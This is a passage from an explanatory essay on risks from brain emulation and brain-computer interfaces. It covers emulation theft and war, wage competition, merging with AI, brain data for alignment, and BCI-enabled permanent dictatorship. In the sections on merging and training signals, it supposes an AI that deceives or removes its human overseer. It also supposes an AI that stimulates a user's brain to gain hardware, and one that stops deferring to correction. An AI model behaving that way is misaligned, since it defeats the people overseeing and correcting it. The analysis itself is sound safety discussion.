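A ban on emulation wouldn't remove the problem. Shulman's 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, applies the argument to any intelligent software that people can copy cheaply, including de novo AI.

### Theft, hacking and war

Even an army of loyal copies runs on computers, so its owner's power depends on keeping control of those computers. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce property rights in computing time. If computing time is easy to steal, they expect emulation to destabilise relations between states more.

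A criminal who breaks into a data centre today can take data or computing time. With emulations, the criminal could also run copies of a skilled hacker on the stolen machines, and each copy could then break into more machines. If every copy captured one new machine a day, a single hacker would become more than a million in twenty days. If defenders recovered machines as quickly as the copies captured them, the group wouldn't grow.

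Thieves could also steal emulated minds. Hanson (1994) warns in *If Uploads Come First* that pirates who stole one copy of an upload might make millions of copies and torture them into working as slaves. If the stolen person were a general or a weapons designer, the pirates would also gain access to everything that person knew. Hanson expects uploads to be wary of travelling as data, and suggests that some would prefer physical bodies with skulls that destroy their contents if anyone breaks in.

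*Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on the forum of the science-fiction project Orion's Arm, picks out one of Eckersley and Sandberg's scenarios, "The Attacker Always Wins". If attackers always won, governments would have a strong reason to attack first, because by waiting they would risk losing their computers and the emulations in their armies. In the Open Philanthropy notes, Eckersley likewise worries that groups of emulations that feared each other would have an incentive to strike first, and that the fighting could escalate in unexpected ways.

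Most such wars would not be existential catastrophes. Bostrom's 2002 paper classes even a world war with conventional weapons as a disaster from which humanity could eventually recover. The harm would be permanent if the war killed everyone, or if the winner used captured computers to build a regime that nobody could remove.

#### Timing and openness

Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If the first emulation needed a whole data centre and thought more slowly than a person, governments might have years to adapt while costs fell. The same breakthrough could produce a million fast workers almost immediately if hardware were already cheap.

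They also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Many scans would then exist by the time anyone could run them, and a large, varied group of people could begin life as emulations together. If scanning were the last step to succeed, the first person scanned might have millions of copies before anyone else had one. Hanson reached a similar conclusion in 1994. He thought a delay would let copies of the first few dozen uploads fill almost every job, and that a more sudden transition could bring military and social instability.

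Eckersley and Sandberg's advice about publishing emulation technology depends on whether the computers that run emulations can be secured. If they can, open research should make the technology safer, because several groups could develop it at about the same time, making a monopoly less likely, and outsiders could look for flaws in the software. If they cannot, openness may be more dangerous, since thieves would already have the software they needed to run emulations on stolen machines. Eckersley and Sandberg see some reason to think security is achievable, and tentatively recommend open science and open-source software. If they are wrong, the decision would be hard to reverse, because nobody can recall code that others have copied.

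Carboncopies rejects the idea that emulation threatens large-scale violence, partly because few humans want to destroy humanity. It also argues that power consumption would expose an attacker, but this holds only if the attacker uses its own hardware. If a thief spread copies across other people's machines, the electricity use would appear on the owners' bills. In 1994, Hanson saw no clear military consequences apart from the speed of the transition. He argued that armies could risk soldiers more readily if they had backups, but this is weak evidence about whether attack would take fewer resources than defence. The two issues are harder to separate if computers are insecure, because a successful attacker could take control of the defender's soldiers.

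### Replacement through competition

Emulations could also push biological people aside without breaking any law. Hanson's 1994 essay explains how, using the example of an emulated contract lawyer who is offered the money to make a copy of herself. The copy would have to find its own job and might have to repay a loan for its hardware. She agrees if its wages would still make its life worth living. Other lawyers may refuse, but if even a few keep agreeing, copies will enter the profession until pay falls to the lowest amount any of them will accept. A large fraction of contract lawyers could then be copies of one person.

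In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that once 1,000 people had been scanned and engineers had found 1,000 useful tweaks, almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Bayesian Investor, in a 2016 piece with the same title, asks whether wages would be 50% above subsistence or only 1%, and thinks Hanson hints at the higher figure. Neither wage would support a biological person, who needs food and housing rather than processor time.

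Biological people could live on investments instead. Hanson assumes that the em economy doubles every month. If returns matched that growth, $1,000 would become about $4.1 million in a year, but someone with no savings would still have nothing. Investors could also become much richer and still lose influence. If spending and taxes reduced their wealth's growth from twelve doublings a year to eleven, they would be about two thousand times richer after the first year, but their share of the world's wealth would have halved. After ten years, their share would be less than a thousandth of its original size. Hanson predicted something similar in 1994, when he told readers who didn't want to be copied to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage".

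#### Hanson's more favourable view

Hanson doesn't regard this society as a catastrophe. Total wealth would rise, so governments could compensate people who lost their wages, and he recommends taxing uploads rather than banning them. Ems would spend most of their time working, but they need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness, and would spend their leisure in spectacularly comfortable and beautiful virtual worlds. According to his book's website, "To most ems, it seems good to be an em." He told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that ems would keep mostly the same range of desires as humans and that he would "love to see their world". He thinks of ems as our descendants, who would find our way of life as strange as we find our ancestors'.

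Hanson also expects ems not to kill their biological investors or take their property. Young workers today don't do this to retirees, partly because they have retired friends and partly because both groups depend on the same laws and banks. Ems who seized human property would weaken the institutions that protected their own retirement. In his 1994 essay, he therefore advises against segregating uploads or treating them as property.

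The economist Bryan Caplan, in a 2016 critique for Econlib, replies that ems would live through millennia in one human year. He calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance would be around 40% per human year. That implies about 100 generations a year. If ems ran at a thousand times human speed and a generation lasted 25 subjective years, there would be only 40, and the chance would be about 18%. Hanson roughly guesses that the em era would last a year or two. Over two years, even the lower figure implies a total risk of about a third.

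Caplan's calculation treats each generation's decision as an independent gamble. Ems who inherited stable institutions might grow less likely to overturn them, and copies of the same few people might not differ much from one generation to the next. But ems might have less reason to protect human property as humans' share of the economy shrank. Caplan doesn't expect a revolt, because he thinks employers would choose docile people to copy. He also doubts that the economy could double every month, since planning rules and shortages of natural resources would slow it down. Slower growth would give people longer to adapt but make their savings less valuable.

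#### Selection of values

Peaceful competition could be catastrophic even if biological people kept their property. Investors would speed up selection among copies by lending most readily to the emulations willing to work hardest for the least pay. The 1994 essay predicts that emulations would lose "frills" that didn't contribute to long-term productivity. They might stop having children, since an adult copy is ready to work immediately.

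Hanson expects much of human character to survive, because brains are hard to edit and people already vary enough for employers to find suitable workers. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes a worse possibility, in which evolution continues to produce complex and intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates the kinds of beings we care about. Friendship or humour could disappear without anyone intending it. Bostrom had classed this erosion of values as a whimper in his 2002 paper, and warned that it could be difficult or impossible to stop once it had begun.

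### Consciousness, identity and suffering

Suppose eventually no biological humans remain, only emulations. If the emulations are conscious and each continues the life of the person it came from, humanity has changed its physical form, possibly without anyone dying. If they are conscious but are new people, the originals have died and the emulations are their successors. Many would consider that a terrible loss, though it need not destroy humanity's potential. If the emulations aren't conscious, they might trade and write novels for millions of years with nobody experiencing any of it. On most views of what makes a future valuable, that would be as bad as extinction.

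Whether a person survives uploading may depend on the method. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) distinguishes gradually replacing parts of a brain from scanning it and loading the result into a computer. Someone who believes that survival requires an unbroken physical process might accept gradual replacement but regard a scan as death followed by the creation of a copy. If continuity of memory and character is enough for survival, either method could preserve the person.

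In another piece for Econlib (2016), Caplan wrote that he doesn't think ems would be conscious. A reader asked why they would then be perfect substitutes for human minds in every other respect. In the comments on Caplan's critique, another reader suggested that engineers might keep the intellect and remove self-awareness, and Hanson answered that nobody knows of a separate part of the brain that produces self-awareness. An accurate emulation should be conscious if consciousness depends only on the brain's causal organisation, but even a perfect one might not be if consciousness depends on something specific to living tissue.

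Talking to emulations wouldn't establish whether they are conscious. Hanson noted in 1994 that an upload must act as if it feels, because it must act like the original brain, and that many people will therefore believe it does. A society could replace itself with unconscious copies while every test appeared to show that the process was safe. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that emulations aren't conscious should therefore put the risk of existential catastrophe from a complete and irreversible replacement at 10% or more. Keeping a large biological population would reduce that risk, though competition might make such a population hard to maintain.

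If emulations are conscious, they could suffer in enormous numbers. A thousand of them running at a thousand times human speed would experience a million subjective years in one calendar year. Hanson thinks that employers would rarely use pain, because they rarely use it on skilled workers today, and that low wages would leave little profit in slavery. Caplan answers that workers today can quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked under the threat of execution. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) considers an earlier stage, when researchers would be emulating animals of uncertain moral status, and proposes judging their treatment by analogy.

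## Whether brain-computer interfaces could keep people in step with AI

Emulation would put human minds on the same hardware as AI. Some technologists hope brain-computer interfaces could give people part of that advantage while leaving them in their bodies. A person can take in a whole room at a glance but can pass information on only by speaking, typing or moving. Computers exchange data billions of times faster, so people may become too slow to direct advanced AI or contribute to its work. Supporters believe a direct link to the brain would remove this delay.

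### The argument for a faster link

Musk repeated the argument to China's state broadcaster in September 2026. He said that people can send out at most about 100 bits per second, while computers can send trillions, according to 每日经济新闻's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026). He compared an AI that fast, even a friendly one, talking to a person with a person talking to a tree. He therefore believes that any technology that speeds up human communication will better align people and machines. He accepts that present devices are far slower than the brain-computer link he wants and mainly show that the technology can work, according to 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026).

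He once expected brain-computer interfaces to do more than improve communication. In a 2016 interview, quoted in the 2021 forum post *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, he said that if everyone who wanted to could merge with AI, nobody would have to fear an AI dictator, because people would collectively be the AI.

In *The Merge* (2017), Altman, who runs OpenAI, is more concerned with rivalry than with speed. He thinks superhuman AI will arrive unless humanity destroys itself first, and that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. He therefore wants people and AI to form one team whose members care about each other. He calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and says it could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot.

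Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs to develop the hardware. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) reports that the company announced itself in January 2026 with $252 million from investors including OpenAI. Merge Labs wants to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound, without implants in brain tissue, and expects the work to take decades. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) explains the investment in more ordinary terms, saying that computers become more useful whenever people can express what they want more directly. According to УНІАН's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*, Altman has said that he wouldn't put an implant in his own head, although he would like to think a question and have ChatGPT answer it.

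In his slides *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, McConaghy reaches the same idea by rejecting the alternatives. He doubts that anyone could unplug a superintelligent system that had spread across many computers, or slow down AI development as a whole. He argues that safety measures added after training fail because people keep finding ways around them. He would instead give human minds a "competitive substrate", meaning hardware on which they could match AI. A computer attached to the brain could offer at least a hundred times the brain's storage and processing power, but the slow connection between the two would waste most of it. McConaghy expects people to begin with glasses that display silent messages and later to accept implants, partly because they will envy the performance of patients who already have them. As the connection improved, more of each person's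 thinking would happen in silicon, until, in his final step, the biological brain was gone.

These proposals combine claims that need to be tested separately. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* divides them into three kinds, following an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg. Under "enhancement", interfaces would make people clever enough to solve the safety problem themselves. Under "merge", people and AI would become a single agent, so the two couldn't come into conflict. Under "alignment aid", recordings from human brains would help developers teach AI what people value. Enhancement and merging both require a device that can read and write brain activity, and according to the post they will probably need breakthroughs in surgery and materials. An alignment aid would only have to read brain activity, perhaps with existing headsets.

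### How much speed an implant could add

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, put the human rate at about a tenth of Musk's figure. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they argue that people think and act at roughly 10 bits per second, although their senses take in about a billion. For example, a fast typist working at 120 words a minute, with five characters to a word, produces ten characters a second, but each carries only about one bit of information because English is so predictable. Zheng and Meister find similar rates in tasks without typing, such as solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. They conclude that thought sets the limit, and predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second and might as well use a telephone.

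Their figure measures what people can do with a stream of choices. It leaves open whether a device could pick up something richer, such as an image that a person can picture but can't draw.

Implants have so far helped patients approach ordinary human speed. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay published by MIT, describes a system built by Willett and colleagues that decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute and got 23.8% of the words wrong. They tested it on one woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. By Zheng and Meister's method of counting, she was sending about 5 bits per second, before any deduction for errors. The system is much faster than the 10 to 15 words a minute that most patients manage with other communication aids, but someone who can talk at 150 words a minute would lose speed by switching to it.

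Cursor control is similar. Neuralink reported in 2024 that Noland Arbaugh, its first patient, had reached 8 bits per second in a test of clicking on targets in a grid. The company's engineers managed about 10 with a mouse.

According to the essay, these systems are unlikely to go much faster than the body because they read the motor cortex, where the brain prepares commands for muscles, and pass those commands to a computer. A device that intercepts instructions to speak receives them only as fast as the patient tries to speak. A faster device would have to decode a thought before the brain turns it into words.

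Few people have implants of this kind. Vance's magazine article *The Merge* (not Altman's essay of the same title) dates Arbaugh's operation to 28 January 2024. Two years later, Observer still described Neuralink's recipients as a handful of patients. The company's pivotal trial and China's approval of NEO have since made wider use possible, but only for people with paralysis or ALS. Губайловский's *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли* describes a more recent demonstration, in which a man who had lost his speech used his implant to give a task to Grok, an AI agent, and to phone his wife in a synthetic voice. A healthy person can do both by talking. УНІАН reports that Neuralink hopes to begin implanting healthy people by 2030.

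#### A research project with instant typing

Suppose a scientist works on a project for 1,000 hours, about six months full-time, and types 80,000 words of notes, code, emails and drafts. At 40 words a minute, the typing takes about 33 hours. If an implant made typing instant but left thinking unchanged, the scientist would finish about four working days early.

Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If typing takes a share p of the work, making it instant multiplies the overall speed by 1/(1 − p). Here p is about 3.3%, so the scientist works about 1.03 times as fast. Instant typing would double the scientist's speed only if typing took up half of the working hours.

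Even a large one-off gain would soon lose its value against AI that kept improving. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a 2021 survey of the arguments, niplav points out that an AI that became twice as fast would cancel the benefit of interfaces that made supervisors twice as fast. If AI doubled in speed every year, a twofold human gain would last a year, and the scientist's 3% gain would last about 18 days.

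#### Thoughts that nobody has put into words

People spend time working out what to type as well as typing it, so typing speed may be the wrong measure. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, describes a headband that would do some of that work. She works at Conduit, a company that trains models to turn brain recordings into text without surgery, so she has an interest in the idea's success. In her picture of 2027, she looks at a chart for ten seconds and is confused by the labels. The headband's model turns this reaction into a 22-word instruction and sends it to an AI agent. That is 132 words a minute, no faster than talking, but she doesn't have to compose the sentence.

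Bashkansky reports that the accuracy of Conduit's model rises linearly with the logarithm of the hours of recording, so each improvement of the same size requires multiplying the data by the same factor. If one improvement required going from 1,000 hours to 10,000, the next would require 100,000.

She doesn't think the decoding has to be perfect. A language model could work out an instruction by combining a faint brain signal with knowledge of what the user is doing, much as a satnav works out which road a car is on by combining a rough position with a map. But the fainter the signal, the more of the instruction comes from the model. This hardly matters when the task is to relabel a chart, but if the instruction is to let an AI system act without supervision, the model might supply an approval the user never gave.

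### Whether people and AI could become one agent

Supporters of merging with AI rarely explain what the combined agent would be. niplav searched for a detailed account and found it worrying that a whole company was built on an idea nobody had spelled out. The fullest attempt niplav found was a long 2017 article by Tim Urban, based on conversations with Musk. Musk expects people to identify with an attached AI as they already do with the older parts of the brain that produce appetite and emotion. People say that they are hungry, not that their limbic system is, and they would likewise feel that they had solved a problem when the AI solved it.

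niplav objects that the limbic system isn't a more intelligent planner with goals of its own. An AI might be. Feeling that its conclusions are one's own could then make matters worse, because a person who mistakes an outside suggestion for a private thought has less reason to check it.

#### What the human part would do

niplav considers several arrangements that might deserve the name. A person could rate possible outcomes, and the AI could search for ways to reach the best ones. People could do the long-term planning and leave short-term tasks to the AI, which would limit its opportunity to form dangerous plans. A person could also have the power to overrule the AI's actions. All of these keep a human in a position to block what the AI is doing. An AI with different goals would therefore have a reason to remove or deceive that human, so merging would be safe only if the AI were already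 aligned.

Shulman, in his 2023 comment, adds that the combination would soon be mostly AI. He thinks enhanced people could keep up with AGI for no more than a few weeks or months, because AI research would accelerate while human brains stayed much the same. If a person and an attached AI each did half of the thinking at first, and the amount done by the AI doubled every month, the brain would be doing less than a thousandth of the total after ten months.

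A person linked to an AI could do a small share of the thinking and still hold much of the power. A president does a tiny fraction of a government's work but can still dismiss ministers and veto laws. That power depends, though, on officials who mostly obey and on enough rival sources of information for the president to notice a lie. Someone whose memory, advice and news all came through the same AI might lack both. Competition is another difficulty, because once AI exceeded human ability at a task, waiting for the human would slow the pair down, and a rival that had left people out could overtake it.

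McConaghy is not worried by the shift. He compares a co-brain to a bicycle or a keyboard, which starts to feel like part of the body with practice, and insists that the growing machine part would still be the person. But a co-brain, unlike a bicycle, could have plans that conflict with its user's. The machine part would remain the same person only if it kept that person's goals as it took over, so the alignment problem would still have to be solved.

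Altman's version has a similar gap. He wants people and AI to care about each other, but a faster connection doesn't by itself change what either side cares about. Family members who talk all day can still fight over an inheritance. If people already merge with AI through telephones and chatbots, as his broad definition implies, they may at least be able to build whatever trust is possible without an implant.

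#### Giving AI access to the brain

Shulman sees no sense in letting an AGI read from and write to human brains unless people already trust it, since the link would be dangerous with an untrustworthy AGI. If the AGI is trying to help, he expects it to understand ordinary speech very well and human thinking to be the slow part, so the link would add little.

niplav describes how the danger could arise. An AI confined to a computer has to persuade someone to give it access to factories or more hardware. If it could stimulate a user's brain directly, it might be able to make the user do so. People have long experience of resisting liars, but evolution never had to protect neurons from an intelligent opponent that could activate them. Restricting the device to a few brain regions would reduce the risk only partly, since those regions connect to the rest, and would also make the device less useful.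 A device that could only read would close this route, although the AI could still learn about its user's weaknesses.

Defenders could reply that the attached computer need not contain an agent, since it might be only a store of memories or a calculator whose software the user controls. Doctors face a related problem with implants that adjust their own stimulation. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* proposes setting safe limits on voltage, frequency and pulse width in advance, with any attempt to exceed them triggering a medical review. Such limits make sense for treating a tremor, but they would also prevent most of the open-ended exchange that merging requires.

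### Brain data as a training signal

Interfaces that only read brain activity might still help developers train AI. Developers already use what people write and which answers they prefer. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, which draws mostly on conversations with the researcher Evan Hubinger, suggests adding recordings of brain activity. A model trained to predict both a person's sentences and the accompanying brain signals might learn to reason as people do, not just to produce the same words. Recordings could also make people's feedback on AI answers more detailed than yes or no, and might help identify someone's values when several explanations fit the same behaviour.

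Hubinger suggested estimating how much meaningful data a person produces in half an hour with and without a device. At 10 bits per second, a typist produces 18,000 bits in that time. A cap with 64 electrodes, each sampled 250 times a second at 16 bits, would record about 460 million bits, roughly 25,000 times as much. Most of that would be noise or activity unrelated to the question.

Developers would also need to know what the signals mean. They could label the recordings by asking people how they felt, but the labels would then repeat any mistakes in the answers. The post leaves open whether this would work better than asking people to rate things from 1 to 10. A commenter replies that brain recordings might show a dozen reactions at once, including amusement, disgust and excitement, which nobody could report separately in real time. Some of the relevant regions lie deep in the brain, where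 headsets record poorly. When the post appeared in 2021, safety researchers had not tried easier measurements such as pupil size and heart rate, because text was cheaper and seemed more promising.

Reading values from the brain may be impossible. niplav doubts that brains store a person's ultimate goals separately from the habits and plans that serve them. A recording of someone's brain responding strongly to money doesn't show whether the person values wealth, security or a parent's approval. A signal can also reflect an impulse the person would reject after a moment's thought, so an AI that learned from first reactions could serve a gambler's craving and ignore their wish to stop.

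More data could even make some AI designs less safe. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. It has a reason to accept correction because the person may have information it lacks. Another commenter on the post warns that an AI able to predict the person accurately would lose this reason and might stop deferring. The person could then no longer correct it if its prediction were slightly wrong.

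Workshop participants have developed these ideas further, but mostly as proposals. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes a proposal to label a large collection of brain recordings with the traits and values they express, and to train a model on them. It also suggests using interfaces to study the neural basis of moral emotions. In Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 5*, a group at another workshop that year listed its obstacles as scarce human data, limited funding and a lack of testable hypotheses. The group proposed trying several approaches and moving effort towards whichever looked most promising.

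Researchers could run a first experiment without implants. They could train two copies of a model on the same people's moral judgements, give one copy those people's brain recordings as well, and test which better predicted the judgements of strangers. If the copy with the recordings did better, that would show that the recordings contained useful information that the judgements lacked. That copy might still not act in the strangers' interests, because a system can use accurate predictions of what people want to manipulate them. Brain data can therefore help AI learn human values, but developers would still need a way to make it act on them.

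### Making people cleverer before AGI

The best argument for enhancement is that it could help people before they eventually fall behind AI. Shulman himself says interfaces could be valuable if they helped people make better early decisions, such as how to align the first AGI. Enhanced researchers would then need their advantage for only a few years. Finding a fatal mistake in a safety plan a month before a company used it would be almost as valuable even if AI outclassed every human a year later.

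Supporters also argue that a few exceptional people can matter more than thousands of capable ones. Someone well beyond today's best mathematicians might find a precise way to make AI accept correction, and someone equally gifted at politics might persuade governments to pause AI development. On this view, a device could be worth building even if it worked for only a dozen people and did not help them type faster.

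But it would have to improve thinking itself. niplav lists possible improvements, including instant access to facts, more reliable long-term memory, and a working memory that holds about eleven items instead of the current seven or so. Researchers might also send each other a complicated idea directly and save hours of explanation. Phones already provide quick access to facts, so an implant would save only seconds. A larger working memory would be far more useful for following a long proof, and direct exchange of ideas could change how teams work. Both would probably require devices that write to the brain much more precisely than present ones do.

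Shulman doubts that engineers could enhance adults much. Many differences in ability between people arise from genes active during early brain development, and a device implanted at thirty can't repeat that process. Editing the genes of embryos might avoid the problem, but the children would need decades to grow up. He expects emulation to be a far more powerful enhancement.

His argument is stronger against raising general intelligence than against adding a particular ability. Writing and computers have made people much more productive without rebuilding their brains, and adults can learn to use new kinds of input. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* cites an experiment by Thomson and colleagues (2013) in which an implant let rats detect infrared light. But adding a sense does not necessarily improve judgement, and the experiment provides little evidence that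 a device could help someone do original research.

#### Whether enhancement could arrive in time

*We have to Upgrade*, the March 2023 post to which Shulman was replying, estimated that people would lose control of AI in about six years (2029) but would need about 15 years (until 2038) to enhance themselves substantially. Both estimates had wide margins of error, and its author hoped that AI could speed up the neuroscience or that AI research would slow down.

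Commenters thought even 15 years was too optimistic. One argued that even with a prototype that reliably made chimpanzees cleverer, adapting it for humans and completing the ethical reviews and trials would probably take 15 years. Another replied that interfaces have an advantage over most safety research, because companies can sell them and governments could fund them on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Companies would certainly fund better electrodes to meet commercial demand. That might do less to improve users' research ability, since patients need help speaking and moving, and most consumers would probably want interfaces for entertainment rather than mathematics.

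niplav objects that implants, like emulated workers, would appeal to AI companies as much as to safety researchers. Suppose that safety research needs another 12 years at its present pace and that AGI is 10 years away. If implants made everyone 30% faster, AGI would arrive in about 7.7 years, but the safety work would take 9.2. If safety researchers alone had implants, they would finish almost a year before AGI arrived, but a manufacturer would have to turn away many of its richest customers to preserve that advantage. niplav also considers whether interfaces could make people wiser, so that more of them would decline to build dangerous AI, but is unsure whether wisdom is separate from intelligence.

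Some people who once worked towards enhancement have changed course. AE Studio's *The neglected approaches approach* says the company started in 2016, planning to build a profitable software business and invest the proceeds in brain-computer interfaces that would make people capable of solving alignment. It turned to alignment research itself as it came to expect advanced AI sooner. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* began a doctorate in neuroscience with similar hopes, but left after concluding that substantial enhancement was 50 to 75 years away. The commenter now works on AI safety and thinks delaying dangerous AI is easier than speeding up the science of enhancement.

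## Whether brain-computer interfaces could entrench or restrain political power

Making people cleverer would require devices far better than today's, but a government that wanted to stay in power might need only much less advanced ones. It would gain a great deal just by learning which officials were secretly disloyal, and more if it could make disloyal thoughts painful.

### Why dictatorships end

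Totalitarian regimes have so far ended because of outside forces, resistance at home or gradual changes in values, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, asks whether totalitarian regimes fell quickly by accident or because such rule can't last. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Hitler's regime lost a war within thirteen years. Because two of these three regimes softened after a leader died, Caplan considers succession the key to a long-lived dictatorship.

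Caplan also describes a dilemma that rulers face while free countries exist. Their country falls behind if they shut future leaders off from the outside world, but those leaders may lose faith in the system if they are allowed to look abroad. A world government would not face this dilemma, so Caplan regards any movement towards one as the main political danger. He considers anything that makes succession easier to be the main technological danger.

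On Econlib in 2008, Caplan quoted his own estimate of a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He admits that this involves guesswork, and says he has never lost a night's sleep over it.

Caplan's chapter also mentions brain scanning. Rafferty (2021) credits him with noticing that it could help dictatorships survive, but objects that he discusses it only briefly, considers only its use for surveillance, and treats it as a danger for the next thousand years rather than the next hundred.

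### From reading minds to controlling them

*A new x-risk factor* (Rafferty, 2020), the forum version of the same argument, begins with surveillance. Cameras and informers can record what people do and say, but a careful official who has stopped believing in the regime can hide that loss of belief from both. A brain-computer interface might expose it. If the device could identify what someone was thinking about and how they felt about it, the police could look for anger whenever the official thought of the leader.

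The government might not have to build the system itself. Rafferty expects companies to collect brain data to improve their products, and points out that even democratic governments already make technology companies hand over information.

Rafferty considers devices that write to the brain more dangerous. A government could use them to cause pain when a person thought about resistance, or to produce affection for the leader and suppress anger. It would then no longer need to find dissidents, because nobody could become one. It could also put an implant in a captured rebel, who would then willingly lead the police to other rebels.

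Laboratory evidence supports only the crude parts of this picture. Experimenters can reinforce or discourage behaviour in mice by stimulating particular neurons, and surgeons have changed patients' moods with electrodes. Making someone love a particular politician is much harder, since the device would have to recognise thoughts about that politician and act on them selectively. A commenter on Rafferty's post adds that people might learn to think about dissent in ways the software didn't punish. The software could adapt, but not always successfully.

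#### A change that goes only one way

Caplan thought a totalitarian state would have to cover the world to be stable. Rafferty thinks brain-computer interfaces would remove this condition, because officials could see how people lived in free countries without being tempted, and nuclear weapons would deter invasion. Free countries could still become dictatorships, as they do now.

Suppose, for illustration, that each free country has a 1% chance per year of becoming a dictatorship and each dictatorship has a 2% chance per year of becoming free. In the long run, about two-thirds of countries will be free at any time. If brain-computer interfaces make dictatorships permanent but leave the 1% chance unchanged, about 37% of the countries that were free at the start will still be free after a century, and about 5% after three centuries.

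All the major powers could become dictatorships this way without any of them conquering the others, but it would probably take a long time. If ten free powers faced these odds independently, the probability that all ten would fall would be about 1% within a century and about 60% within three centuries. Rafferty likewise expects most of the danger to come after 2100, but argues that people should act earlier, because each country that falls makes the problem harder to solve.

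#### Whom a regime would have to control

A ruler might never need to implant most of the population. Another commenter could think of no successful revolt against a dictatorship without some defections from the elite, and described the fall of Ceaușescu in Romania as a coup by the security services with street protests as a backdrop. If this is right, a ruler could get most of the protection from revolt by monitoring senior officers, police and party officials. A surgical team doing five operations a day, 250 days a year, could implant 10,000 such people in eight years, and ten teams could do it in under ten months.

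The ruler would remain a weak point because, as the same commenter notes, dictators die in accidents and change their minds. Rafferty answers that a dictator could alter an heir's brain slightly to ensure loyalty. A rival who seized the control equipment might also take over an obedient country, and its people would be freed only if the new ruler chose to switch the system off.

### Rafferty's calculation

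Rafferty estimates the probability of a permanent, worldwide dictatorship of this kind within the next hundred years by multiplying five factors. Each factor is the probability of an event given that the events above it in the table have happened.

| Factor | Event | Cautious estimate | Less cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (development) | Interfaces capable of this kind of surveillance or control are developed and come into mass use | 70% | 85% |
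| E (establishment) | At least one government uses them to control a large part of its population, roughly a fifth | 30% | 70% |
| S (spread) | Such dictatorships rule all the major powers, either as one world state or as several states | 5% | 10% |
| R (reach) | Their control extends to practically everyone | 90% | 95% |
| L (lasting) | The system survives until humanity and its descendants are extinct | 90% | 95% |
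| D × E × S × R × L | Permanent worldwide dictatorship | 0.85% | 5.4% |

The 70% estimate for development depends partly on a comparison with AGI. Rafferty assumes that these interfaces will be easier to build than AGI, and cites a 2011 survey of machine intelligence researchers that implied a 50% chance of AGI by 2100. The survey predates large language models. Faster progress in AI has made AGI seem closer, but it doesn't necessarily bring control of the brain closer, because surgeons and neuroscientists still have to experiment on living tissue.

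Rafferty also cites a 2011 survey in which 86% of interface researchers expected a product for healthy users within ten years. This is weak evidence for a device that could be used to police thoughts, because a gaming headset would count as a product for healthy users.

Rafferty counts 54 authoritarian governments in 2019 and another 37 that mixed authoritarian and democratic features. Any of these governments could be the first to establish such a regime. Unlike a nuclear weapon, an interface needs no rare material that other countries can withhold, and governments will probably prefer devices made at home because they won't trust a foreign company with their citizens' brains. The definition may be too strict, because a regime that monitored only its elite would not reach the required fifth of the population but might be almost as hard to overthrow.

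The spread factor reduces the total most. Rafferty thinks nuclear weapons make world conquest unlikely, and that a superpower is more likely to spread its devices to countries that depend on it. Rafferty thinks the most likely path is that countries fall separately, one after another, but a hundred years is a short time for that to happen everywhere.

How many people a world dictatorship could reach and whether it would last matter much less. Rafferty expects such a regime to find almost everyone with or without interfaces, and doesn't think a few isolated survivors would change humanity's future. One commenter doubts that the regime would have a 90% chance of lasting, since a nuclear war or famine might destroy it without destroying humanity.

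Rafferty is moderately confident that the estimate is correct to within a factor of ten, and accepts that people could reasonably ignore the risk if the estimate were a hundred times too high.

#### The comparison with Caplan

Rafferty spreads Caplan's 5% evenly over a thousand years, which gives about 0.5% per century. From that baseline, Rafferty concludes that interfaces would almost double the risk of global totalitarianism under the cautious estimate and raise it almost elevenfold under the other.

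This overstates what the calculation can show. The 0.85% is the total probability of a catastrophe in which governments use interfaces, and some of those governments might have built a permanent dictatorship without them. If a quarter of these catastrophes would have happened anyway, interfaces would add about 0.64 percentage points. To estimate the increase, Rafferty would have to compare the risk in otherwise similar worlds with and without interfaces.

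Caplan calls his figure unconditional, meaning that it takes account of everything he knew, and he already had brain scanning in mind, so the figure doesn't describe that second world. The two estimates also concern different events, since Caplan's regime has to last a thousand years and Rafferty's has to last until there are no people left. Caplan also doesn't claim that the danger is the same in every century.

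### Shulman's objections

In a long comment on Rafferty's post, Shulman said that the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford until it closed in 2024, had looked at the subject every few years in unpublished work but had not found it promising enough to pursue very heavily. When a reader pointed niplav to the comment, niplav wondered why the institute had never published the work.

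#### AGI may come first

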